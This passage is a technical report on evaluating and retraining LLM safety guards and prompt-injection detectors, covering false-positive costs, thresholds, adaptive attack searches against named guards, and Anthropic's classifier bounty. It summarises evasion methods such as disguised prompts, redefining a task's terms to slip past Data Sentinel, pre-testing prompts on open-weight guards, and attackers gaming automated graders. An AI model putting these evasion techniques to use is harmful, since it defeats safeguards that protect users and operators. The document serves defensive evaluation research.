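Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell from 100% to 92% on all three datasets (and by 6 points for Llama Guard 2). The starting score was perfect partly because Lv and colleagues counted a label as reliable only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a person agreed on it. They don't divide the lost 8 points into misses and false positives. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the errors there are presumably misses, which would mean the guard got better at catching altered requests and worse at catching some plain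 ones, as Adversarial Prompt Shield did when Kim and colleagues trained it with noise. Lv and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the other two datasets, so we don't know how many false positives the training added.

### What one extra percentage point costs

In an example with invented numbers, a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Retraining raises the guard's recall from 85% to 95% and its false positive rate from 1% to 2%.

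| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 850 | 950 | +100 |
| Attacks missed | 150 | 50 | −100 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 9,990 | 19,980 | +9,990 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are attacks | 7.8% | 4.5% | −3.3 points |

The retrained guard catches 100 more attacks and blocks 9,990 more harmless prompts, or about 100 for each extra attack. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $\Delta r$ the rise in recall and $\Delta f$ the rise in the false positive rate, then

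$$\frac{\text{extra harmless prompts blocked}}{\text{extra attacks caught}}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta r}$$

The trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. That may well be true for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for mild insults. If both errors did equal harm, the trade would be worthwhile only if the false positive rate rose by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hides this, because a 10-point gain in recall then easily outweighs a 1-point rise in false positives.

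### Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks

The first remedy is to give the guard harmless examples of every form that its attacks take, as WildGuardMix and DARWIN-Guard's training loop do.

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, applied the idea to a whole dataset for detecting prompt injections. He divided the training data into cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages, and matched the attacks in each cell with harmless text of similar topic, format and length. The detector was a linear classifier based on short sequences of characters. The reported figures imply that it flagged roughly 30% of harmless test prompts before the matching was made stricter. Afterwards it flagged roughly 5%, and its recall fell only from 93% to 91%. The two versions had different test sets, so cleaner test data may explain part of the change. In a separate experiment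 with an earlier version of the data, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.837 to 0.788 as unmatched data replaced the matched data.

Matching worked much less well for text that quotes an attack to discuss it. Corll's detector had a false positive rate of 51.9% on security reports and similar documents. Such a document can contain the same characters as a real attack, so a detector that uses only short sequences has little chance of telling them apart. The small version of Prompt Guard 2, which uses more context, still flagged 21.3% of these documents.

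### Using harmless traffic from the deployment

The second remedy is to train the guard model on harmless prompts from the service itself, because developers can't predict everything that its users will write. A software company's users paste in error logs and configuration files, while a hospital's staff ask about lethal doses. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for a layered defence, and most of the errors involved legitimate text that reads like instructions, such as documentation of system commands.

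When a service has no traffic yet, examples generated for its particular setting can help train its guard. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a guard on such data in *CAPTURE* and report large reductions in both misses and false positives. They measured these reductions on their own test sets, so the results don't show how the guard would perform on prompts from real users.

As with the WildChat logs, people have to check real traffic before they label it "safe". In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a sample of supposed false positives included a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the detector had correctly flagged. Such labelling errors distort measurement as well as training. In the invented example, one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, so even a perfect guard would seem to have a false positive rate of 0.1% if the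 operator assumed that all traffic was harmless. To measure rates this low, an operator needs people to read the flagged prompts.

Operators should also keep some of the checked traffic for testing only, preferably from later dates and different users.

### Fixing the threshold by the false positive rate

Retraining changes a guard's scores, so the same threshold of 0.5 can produce a very different false positive rate afterwards. The third remedy is to choose an acceptable false positive rate and work out the threshold from it. If an operator has 100,000 harmless prompts and accepts a rate of 0.1%, the guard may flag 100 of them, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 101st-highest score. The operator repeats this after every round of training, using prompts that the guard has not trained on.

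Suppose the operator in the earlier example raises the retrained guard's threshold until its false positive rate is back to 1%. If recall is then 90%, retraining has improved it by five points. If recall falls back to 85%, the operator could have gotten the same initial rise in recall and false positives by lowering the old guard's threshold instead of retraining it.

Raising the detection threshold works only if harmless prompts tend to score lower than attacks. Corll used it to reduce the false positive rate on security documents from 51.9% to 12.3%, but doesn't report how many attacks the detector still caught at that setting. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* reports 143 false positives that one configuration of the defence produced and another avoided. Half of these scored between 0.45 and 0.52. Many attacks scored in the same range, so a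 threshold high enough to let the harmless prompts through would also have let through a comparable number of attacks. Separating prompts with overlapping scores requires better training data or a different detector.

### Escalating doubtful prompts instead of blocking them

The fourth remedy leaves the guard's false alarms in place but reduces the harm they do. Instead of blocking a flagged prompt, the system sends it to a slower, more accurate check, such as a larger guard, a human reviewer, or a classifier that looks at the main model's response. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* finds that checking the response is particularly useful, because it can show that a suspicious-looking document had no effect on the model's behaviour. Corll intends his detector as a first layer, with later layers to handle the cases it can't resolve.

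In the invented example, the retrained guard flags 20,930 prompts a day, about 2% of traffic. Suppose the second check blocks 90% of the attacks among those prompts and 5% of the harmless ones.

| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old guard alone | 850 | 9,990 |
| Retrained guard alone | 950 | 19,980 |
| Retrained guard with a second check | 855 | 999 |

The combined system blocks slightly more attacks than the old guard did, and it blocks a tenth as many harmless prompts. This makes adversarial training much more attractive, since the first guard can be trained for high recall while the second restores precision. The calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on the prompts the first guard flags as it is on others. If both guards have learned the same shortcut, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The second check also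 can't catch the 50 attacks that the first guard misses, because they never reach it.

Escalation also adds expense and delay. A second model could easily check 20,930 prompts a day, but human reviewers spending one minute on each would need about 350 hours. Users whose prompts go to a reviewer may wait so long that the delay is effectively a refusal.

### Comparing guards at the same false positive rate

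Any guard can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate. Corll reports that his detector caught 96% of the attacks in a test set, compared with 44% for the small version of Prompt Guard 2. But it flagged 11.2% of the 276 harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 5.1%. If both had flagged the same share of harmless prompts, the gap in recall would be smaller, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

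Qi and colleagues also compared guards at their default settings. This isn't a problem when one guard has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate. DARWIN-Guard, for example, has higher average recall than YuFeng-XGuard (95.0% to 89.0%) and flags fewer harmless prompts on XSTest (2.4% to 6.0%) and JBB-Benign, so a lower threshold can't explain its lead. But when a guard has higher recall and more false positives, as DARWIN-Guard's reduced versions do, results at default settings can't establish which guard is better.

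To compare guards fairly, testers should give them all the same harmless prompts, set each threshold so that every guard flags the same share, and then measure recall on the same attacks. That share should match the false positive rate the operator intends to use, because a guard that leads at 5% may trail at 0.1%. If one guard returns only a label, testers can measure its false positive rate and adjust the other guards' thresholds to match.

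False positive rates are comparable only if they are measured on the same harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the small Prompt Guard 2 had lower recall and a higher false positive rate in Corll's test than in Meta's own benchmark (88.7% recall at a 1% false positive rate). The two tests use different prompts, so the results could both be right.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and real traffic

Many developers measure false positives on XSTest or OR-Bench. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench has many more harmless prompts, most of them written by language models. Both help show whether a guard reacts to alarming words, and a rise in false positives after retraining is a good reason to check whether the guard has learned a new shortcut. These benchmarks don't show how many harmless prompts a guard would block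 in use.

The main reason is that benchmarks and real traffic contain different mixes of prompts. Real traffic consists mostly of requests that no guard should find difficult, plus some that benchmark designers didn't anticipate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text guards on ordinary harmless prompts and on deliberately difficult ones. The reported figures imply that the false positive rate was 65 percentage points higher on the difficult prompts for one guard, but only 9 points higher for the other, so no single conversion factor could turn a score on difficult prompts into a rate on ordinary traffic. A benchmark can also underestimate the false positive rate on real traffic, since a guard may do well on short English questions but wrongly flag long documents, program code or other languages.

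Measuring false positives on the wrong harmless examples can be misleading, as it was for a detector of poisoned memories in AI agents (not a guard model). Its developers first measured false positives on sessions where a planted attack had failed. In a later test, the detector flagged 41.2% of truly harmless sessions, according to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026).

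Small benchmarks also can't measure the low false positive rates that large services need. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several classifiers made no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for their false positive rate extends to 2.9%. On a million harmless prompts a day, that range allows up to about 29,000 false alarms. A perfect score on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts would lower the upper limit only to about 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence, a guard would have to make no false alarms on around 3,700 harmless prompts.

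Developers can also train on these benchmarks or on similar prompts. DARWIN-Guard's harmless training prompts come from OR-Bench, so a test on OR-Bench would partly measure memorization. XSTest and JBB-Benign are separate datasets, but they also contain harmless requests that sound harmful. The guard's good results on them are therefore weaker evidence that it avoids false positives on logs, contracts or medical notes. Operators can measure those false positives only on their own traffic, as Anthropic does when it reports the share of production traffic that its classifiers refuse.

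## Testing a retrained guard with attackers who adapt to it

Two guards set to the same false positive rate can be compared fairly on the same attacks, but real attackers can switch to new ones. To measure how much protection retraining added, a developer has to freeze the new guard and search for new attacks against it. Outside researchers have run such searches against several widely used guards and got past most of them on most goals, often within a few dozen attempts.

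### An example with 200 goals

In an invented example, a tester runs the same search, with the same query budget, for each of 200 harmful goals against a guard before and after retraining. The tester also replays the old attacks against the retrained guard.

| Test | Goals on which an attack succeeded | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the original guard | 160 | 80% |
| Old attacks replayed against the retrained guard | 10 | 5% |
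| New search against the retrained guard | 150 | 75% |

Retraining cut the attack success rate (ASR) on the old attacks from 80% to 5%, an apparent gain of 75 percentage points. The new search still succeeded 75% of the time against the retrained guard, so the retained gain is only 5 points. The guard now blocks nearly all the prompts it was retrained on, but the attacker has found other ways to reach most of the same goals.

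Both searches need the same budget. If the tester allowed 500 attempts per goal the first time and 50 the second, some of the fall in ASR would come from the smaller budget. Even the 5-point difference could be due to chance. With 200 goals per search, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 points if the two searches are treated as independent samples.

A search that never succeeds also leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent trials is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

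$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided kind of interval used above for false positives would extend to 1.8%.) With only 50 trials, the one-sided bound is 5.8%. These bounds apply only to the same attacker, with the same budget, on similar goals. A better attacker might succeed on most of them.

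### Running the test

1. Freeze the original guard, the retrained guard and the main model. Freeze everything else that affects the outcome too, including text normalisation and the rule for reading the guard's output.
2. Set each guard's threshold so that both flag the same share of the same harmless prompts.
3. State what the attacker can see (the decision, the score or the weights) and how many queries each goal allows. State also whether the attacker can use what it learned on one goal for the next.
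4. Run a fresh search against each version, using an attacker that responds to that version's output. Replay the old attacks as well, to measure the apparent gain.
5. Check that each successful prompt still asks for the original thing, and that the same prompt gets past the guard and makes the main model do it.
6. Report the ASR, the number of queries to the first success, and the false positive rate.

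The rule for interpreting a guard's output matters because some guards don't always give a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that one of NVIDIA's guards wrote a conversational answer instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and one of IBM's did so in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. A system that blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe" would treat all the conversational answers as approvals.

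*Gandalf the Red* (2025) argues that any security test should measure how much a defence hampers ordinary users, which most proposed tests leave out. Even a test that compares systems at the same false positive rate may use an unrealistic rate. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) set all the classifier systems they compared to refuse 15% of harmless requests, and acknowledged that this rate was impractically high for most products and favoured the defender.

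Testing the whole system excludes prompts that fool the guard but have been changed so much that the main model can no longer answer them. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that because a guard is a separate classifier, an attacker can work on evading it and on eliciting a harmful answer more or less independently. The attack still has to do both with one prompt.

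Automated scoring needs checking by hand. Nasr and colleagues trained one of their attackers with reinforcement learning, and it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the main model likely to echo it. This earned a high score without showing any real weakness in the defence, so they verified their successful attacks manually.

### Seven attackers against Qwen3Guard

A low ASR may mean that the guard is strong or that the search was weak. Qi and colleagues show how much a weak search can lower ASR. Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of HarmBench's harmful requests in their plain form. The researchers then attacked it with seven automated methods, each limited to 60 queries per request.

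| Attacker | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 58.7% | 42.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 64.5% | 35.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 79.2% | 25.0 |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 81.5% | 20.4 |
| MAGIC | 82.5% | 17.3 |
| MAJIC | 84.2% | 15.7 |
| DARWIN-Attack | 99.7% | 2.7 |

The ASR varied by 41 points between attacks, even though the guard and budget were the same in every row. A developer who tested only with TAP would have concluded that the guard blocked attacks on about two-fifths of the goals, but DARWIN-Attack failed on only about one request in 400. On AdvBench, DARWIN-Attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, using an average of 5.8 queries.

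The average of 2.7 queries probably understates how many an attacker with no earlier attempts to draw on would need. DARWIN-Attack records which disguises worked and uses that record on later requests. Qi and colleagues let the other methods keep their records too, but ran those methods with their default settings, which may suit Qwen3Guard less well.

These attacks also had to get past only the guard, since no main model had to answer. (The result hardly changed, at 99.2%, when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the judge of intent.) When Qi and colleagues attacked chat models that had no separate guard, DARWIN-Attack averaged 18.4 queries against GPT-5.5 and 28.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it failed on more than a fifth of the requests to Claude. A system with both a guard and a well-trained model should be harder to break than either alone, but how much harder depends on whether the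 disguises that get past the guard also work on the model.

This result is for Qwen3Guard before hardening in DARWIN's loop. It shows that high recall on plain requests is almost no evidence that a guard will catch this kind of attack.

### Four prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors built by others. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector have public weights, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. Their Prompt Guard results concern the version that Meta released after the spacing bypass, since they cite the LlamaFirewall paper and used the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 in a contest for human attackers.

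The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. An attack succeeded if the agent performed the attacker's task, such as sending an email to a particular address. This measures the whole system, because the injected text had to get past the detector and also cause the agent to follow its instructions.

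The attacker was a search program that could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. In each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given some earlier attempts and the system's responses to them, and it wrote new attempts. Another model rated how close each attempt came to succeeding, and the program kept a varied set of the best. The program also received the detector's decision and confidence score.

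The table shows the results when Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
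| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the search succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard still did better than the other detectors, and the search succeeded 100% of the time without a detector. But the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such apparent robustness would hold at a false positive rate users would tolerate. Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced the agent's task completion, but it also stopped very few attacks, and even the fixed attack succeeded almost as often as it did with no detector.

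The medians leave out the combinations on which the search failed, which make up 29% of the total for PIGuard. Counting each failure as more than 800 queries would raise the median for every detector, and most of all for PIGuard. A graph of the ASR at each query budget would avoid this problem and let an operator look up the result for the number of attempts its service allows.

The choice of agent also affected the results. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It succeeded 81% of the time with Protect AI, but that figure excludes tasks that the detector made impossible by removing the information the attacker wanted. The headline results of 90% or more came from tests of the detectors with a model that was already easy to attack without them.

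### How far the injection results apply

Most of these tests involved prompt injection, which is harder for a detector to recognise than many jailbreaks. A request for a nerve agent is harmful wherever it appears, but an instruction to log a change by deleting a temporary file could be either a company's real procedure or an attack. Many of the successful injections looked this ordinary, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector couldn't flag them out of context without also flagging a lot more text that is harmless. The same detectors might do better against attacks that have to mention something dangerous, though Qi and colleagues' results on different guards suggest that such attacks can also succeed.

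Letting the attacker see the confidence score is realistic for PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector, because anyone can download them and read the score directly. For Model Armor, seeing the score may have given the attacker more help than a real one would get.

People also succeeded in the contest, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defence, if any, was in place. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also used in the automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the difference comes from having so many attackers. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

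The contest also shows why the success rate per attempt can mislead. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions worked without a detector and 23.8% worked with Prompt Guard 2. The detector can't have made the agent that much easier to fool, so participants probably put different amounts of effort into the two challenges or resubmitted variations of attacks that had already worked. Counting the goals an attacker achieves at least once within a stated budget is less sensitive to such behavior.

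### Defences trained against attacks

Data Sentinel is a closer test of adversarial training. Its detector is a language model that must repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If it fails to repeat the key, the system concludes that the text contains an injection. Its developers trained it with a minimax objective, combining an inner attack with outer training as Mądry and colleagues did for images. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including when they attacked it with GCG.

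Nasr and colleagues bypassed the detector in every case they tried. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack it, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. The attacker tried to make the main model classify messages as spam or non-spam when the user had asked it to classify their sentiment as positive or negative, or the reverse. The main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would with no defence. The successful attack redefined the terms of the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the detector could still repeat its key.

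Early in training, the attacker made simple attempts and failed. It then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped after the first phase would have reported that Data Sentinel was robust. The attacker had unusual access, though, because its training score depended on the probability that the detector would repeat the secret key.

Other tests gave similar but less extreme results. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of Data Sentinel and two other defences and write attacks tailored to each one, which raised the attack success rate by up to 50–60%. *WARD* (2026) reports that adaptive injections got past Data Sentinel about 46% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 84% depending on the benchmark. The minimax training may therefore have helped on some tasks, but it did not provide general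 protection.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections, is a real case that closely resembles the invented example. It is a main model, not a guard, but Nasr and colleagues tested it and the original Llama in the same way.

| Model | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

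Training improved robustness by 30 points against the fixed attack but by only 4 points against the adaptive search, although attacks took more than twice as many queries. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier work on images, where only training that searched for new attacks as it ran gave meaningful robustness.

Layered classifiers can also be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. McKenzie and colleagues built a layered system and tested it on a set of especially dangerous requests. Standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack designed for the system succeeded 71% of the time.

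### New prompts that don't adapt

Newly written prompts can reveal a guard's weaknesses even without a search for attacks. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and on 145 that he wrote, many of them framed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

These accuracy figures count both missed unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged harmless ones, and the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that approves nearly everything will score much better on the public set. The last two columns below estimate unsafe recall, the share of unsafe prompts each guard caught, assuming that it classified the 10 new harmless prompts as accurately as the public ones.

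| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Almost all of Llama Guard 3's reported 26-point drop disappears, and the model missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and very large.

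Young suggests that the guards may have done worse on the new prompts because they had been trained on the public ones, but acknowledges that his results can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. One of his examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow a model to answer. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Young presented each prompt once and didn't revise it in response to a guard's verdict, so his results measure how the guards handle unfamiliar prompts, not how they handle attackers who adapt.

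When developers publish a guard's training data, researchers can check it for overlap with benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and other documents, in PIGuard's training set. PIGuard's score on BIPIA is therefore weak evidence of how well it catches new attacks. The training set also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a second benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's response. Training on these prompts did not help PIGuard catch the same instructions inside tool responses. It caught 52.1% of the InjecAgent responses containing them and 55.8% of those containing the other nine instructions.

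Researchers continue to publish tests with fixed prompts. *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors released in September 2026, draws its attacks from six fixed types and explicitly excludes attackers who adapt to the detector. Such a benchmark is still easy to rerun after each round of training and can show that a guard has become worse.

### Whether the tests ask too much

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the median successful injection took between 21 and 46 queries against the four detectors, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, which one person could try in an afternoon. Developers can object that no guard could pass a test with an unlimited budget and that real attackers have limits, but this objection is much weaker here than against white-box attacks such as GCG, with its 256,000 queries.

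Account bans and rate limits make attacks somewhat harder. If a service closes an account after five blocked prompts, as in the earlier example, an attacker who needs 46 queries would use up nine accounts before succeeding, provided that the guard flags every failed attempt. But DARWIN-Attack, which averages 2.7 queries against Qwen3Guard, would usually succeed before the first ban. Attackers can also run a guard with public weights on their own hardware, find prompts that pass, and submit only those. Bans and rate limits then restrict only the attempts needed to get an answer from the main model. In an injection attack, the attacker may not need an account on the victim's service, because they may be able to practise on a private copy of a similar agent.

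A ban rule works best when the guard and the main model are both private and the guard catches most failed attempts. To include such a rule in a test, the tester could end each run after the fifth blocked prompt, charge the attacker for a new account, and report the cost of a success as well as the number of queries.

Researchers still disagree about how much it helps to make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", since they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But Schulhoff, one of the paper's main contributors, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrails don't work, partly because the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has about a million digits. On this view, even a claim to catch 99% of attacks means little, because nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

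An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the number of attempts it takes to find one matters more than the number of possible prompts. If a guard missed 1% of an attacker's attempts at random, the first success would take 100 attempts on average, whether there were a thousand possible prompts or vastly more. That would stop someone who gives up after trying a jailbreak copied from a forum, but a program can easily make 100 attempts, and one that uses refusals to choose its next attempt needs fewer.

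The value of making attackers need more attempts therefore depends on the harm a successful attack could do. An operator that wants fewer spam messages benefits if each message takes three times as many attempts, because many spammers will go elsewhere. If a single success could help someone kill many people, raising the median number of queries from 13 to 46 provides very little protection.

### Whether any retrained guard has kept its gain

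No independent adaptive test published by October 2026 appears to show an open guard keeping most of the gain that retraining gave it on fixed attacks. The closest candidate is PIGuard, whose developers added attacks in 17 formats to its training data. Nasr and colleagues found that it lowered the adaptive ASR by 26 to 39 points, depending on the agent. But they compared it with no detector, not with a version trained without the added attacks, so the improvement could come from the rest of its training or from flagging more text.

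Developers report better results from their own tests. WARD's developers trained their guard for web agents against an adaptive attacker and report that the guard stayed robust under further adaptive attacks, including some from a different attacker on tasks unlike those in its training. But when Zhang and colleagues used a small WARD guard to protect web agents, the researchers' fake pop-ups succeeded in about 90% of runs. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tested its detector against an attacker that tried both to mislead the main model and to lower the detector's confidence, and reports only a slight rise in missed attacks. Nobody outside the project seems to have repeated that test.

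Many of these tests are also small. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studies attacks that add decoy text to a harmful request. Before training, the guard judged 75.0% of attacks from held-out families safe, and after training it judged very few of them safe. The paper's adaptive test used only 50 prompts and one random seed. Even if every attack in a test of that size failed, the true success rate could be as high as 5.8%.

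*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* comes closest to the right design. Its detector, LADE, looks for signs of harm inside the main model. The researchers attacked LADE and several guard models on 50 harmful prompts, using a version of GCG adapted to each system, and every system became less accurate. They then added examples of successful evasion to LADE's training and ran the attack again from the start against the new version, and the added examples still helped. The researchers describe this as a practical way to deal with failures a developer has already observed, but say it does not guarantee robustness to other adaptive attacks.

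## Hardening a deployed system through two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented guards in commercial use. For each of two generations, the company has published how much effort people spent attacking the classifiers, the vulnerabilities they found and the share of real traffic refused. The classifiers cover only one narrow subject, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the tests were for universal jailbreaks, because someone building such a weapon would need reliable answers to many different questions.

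### Rules, synthetic data and disguises

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining school chemistry is harmless. Making a fake ID also counts as harmless, since this classifier has to recognise only chemical weapons. The researchers turned the rules into training data in four ways:

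1. A language model trained to answer any request wrote queries for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals.
2. Augmentation added translations, paraphrases, different system prompts and rewrites in known jailbreak styles, both alone and in combination.
3. In automated red teaming, a model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlined a new attack conversation and then wrote out each turn.
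4. Contractors supplied a pool of ordinary harmless queries.

The researchers trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies. The reply classifier gives a score $p_\tau$ after each token, and the system stops the reply as soon as one score passes the threshold. What counts after $t$ tokens is therefore the highest score so far:

$$s_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\,p_\tau$$

A single wrongly high token score is enough to cut off a 1,000-token reply. Training on the maximum score from the start was unstable, because each example then corrects the score at only one token. The researchers began by training on every token's score and shifted gradually to the maximum.

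### Which parts of the training helped

Sharma and colleagues measured how many jailbreak attempts the classifiers caught at a fixed false positive rate. Detection generally improved with more kinds of augmentation, more training data and a larger classifier.

Data generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40% compared with classifiers trained without it, which still had the contractors' harmless queries. The rules covered harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. Removing any one of these groups made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads replies. As with PIGuard and DARWIN-Guard, harmless examples close to the boundary gave a benefit that a general pool could not. They let the researchers set a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary prompts.

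Attacks from automated red teaming had a smaller and less certain role. Together with harmless questions added to balance them, they made up less than 2% of the training examples. When the researchers trained on every attack that drew a harmful reply, the classifiers refused too many ordinary prompts. Many of the harmful replies did not answer the original question, so the attacks mostly added noise. The researchers then kept only attacks whose replies contained much of what an unrestricted model would have said.

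The filtered attacks improved the version used in the bug bounty, but the researchers left them out of the next version because the accompanying harmless questions were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels less clear. They give no figures for either effect. Without those attacks, the later version is mainly an example of large-scale static augmentation, with rules that developers can revise when they notice a weakness.

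### The bounty and the public demo

For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions. In February 2025, Anthropic added the results of a week-long public demo to its blog post on the classifiers.

| | Bounty | Public demo |
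|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10, on CBRN weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Highest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Participants who got answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline case |

The demo system held for five days, but four participants cleared every level during the last two days. Their methods included role-play, coded text and innocent substitutes for sensitive words. (Anthropic's later summary places the universal jailbreak in the bounty, but the original post dates it to the demo.) Demo participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Bounty participants got less feedback and faced a much stricter system.

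That strictness is the main reservation about the bounty. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Its survival through thousands of hours of attack shows that a classifier can resist skilled people when its operator accepts a very high refusal rate, but it is little evidence of how well a version set for ordinary use would resist them.

The finding of no universal jailbreak also depends on the threshold for success. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine contained answers to more than six. Those nine could count as universal jailbreaks in the usual sense of a strategy that works on most questions in a domain. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. The researchers also found that the best reports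 mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected terms, so those reports probably overstate how much useful information the model revealed.

One reported attack that seemed to succeed completely had exploited a software error that retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

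### How much a partial jailbreak is worth

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because partial ones may be of little use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the most successful bounty participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of finishing is then

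$$(0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5)^N=0.77^N$$

For 50 steps, this is about 2 in a million, compared with 7.7% for someone using an unguarded model. The researchers describe the reduction as about five orders of magnitude and stress that the calculation is only an illustration.

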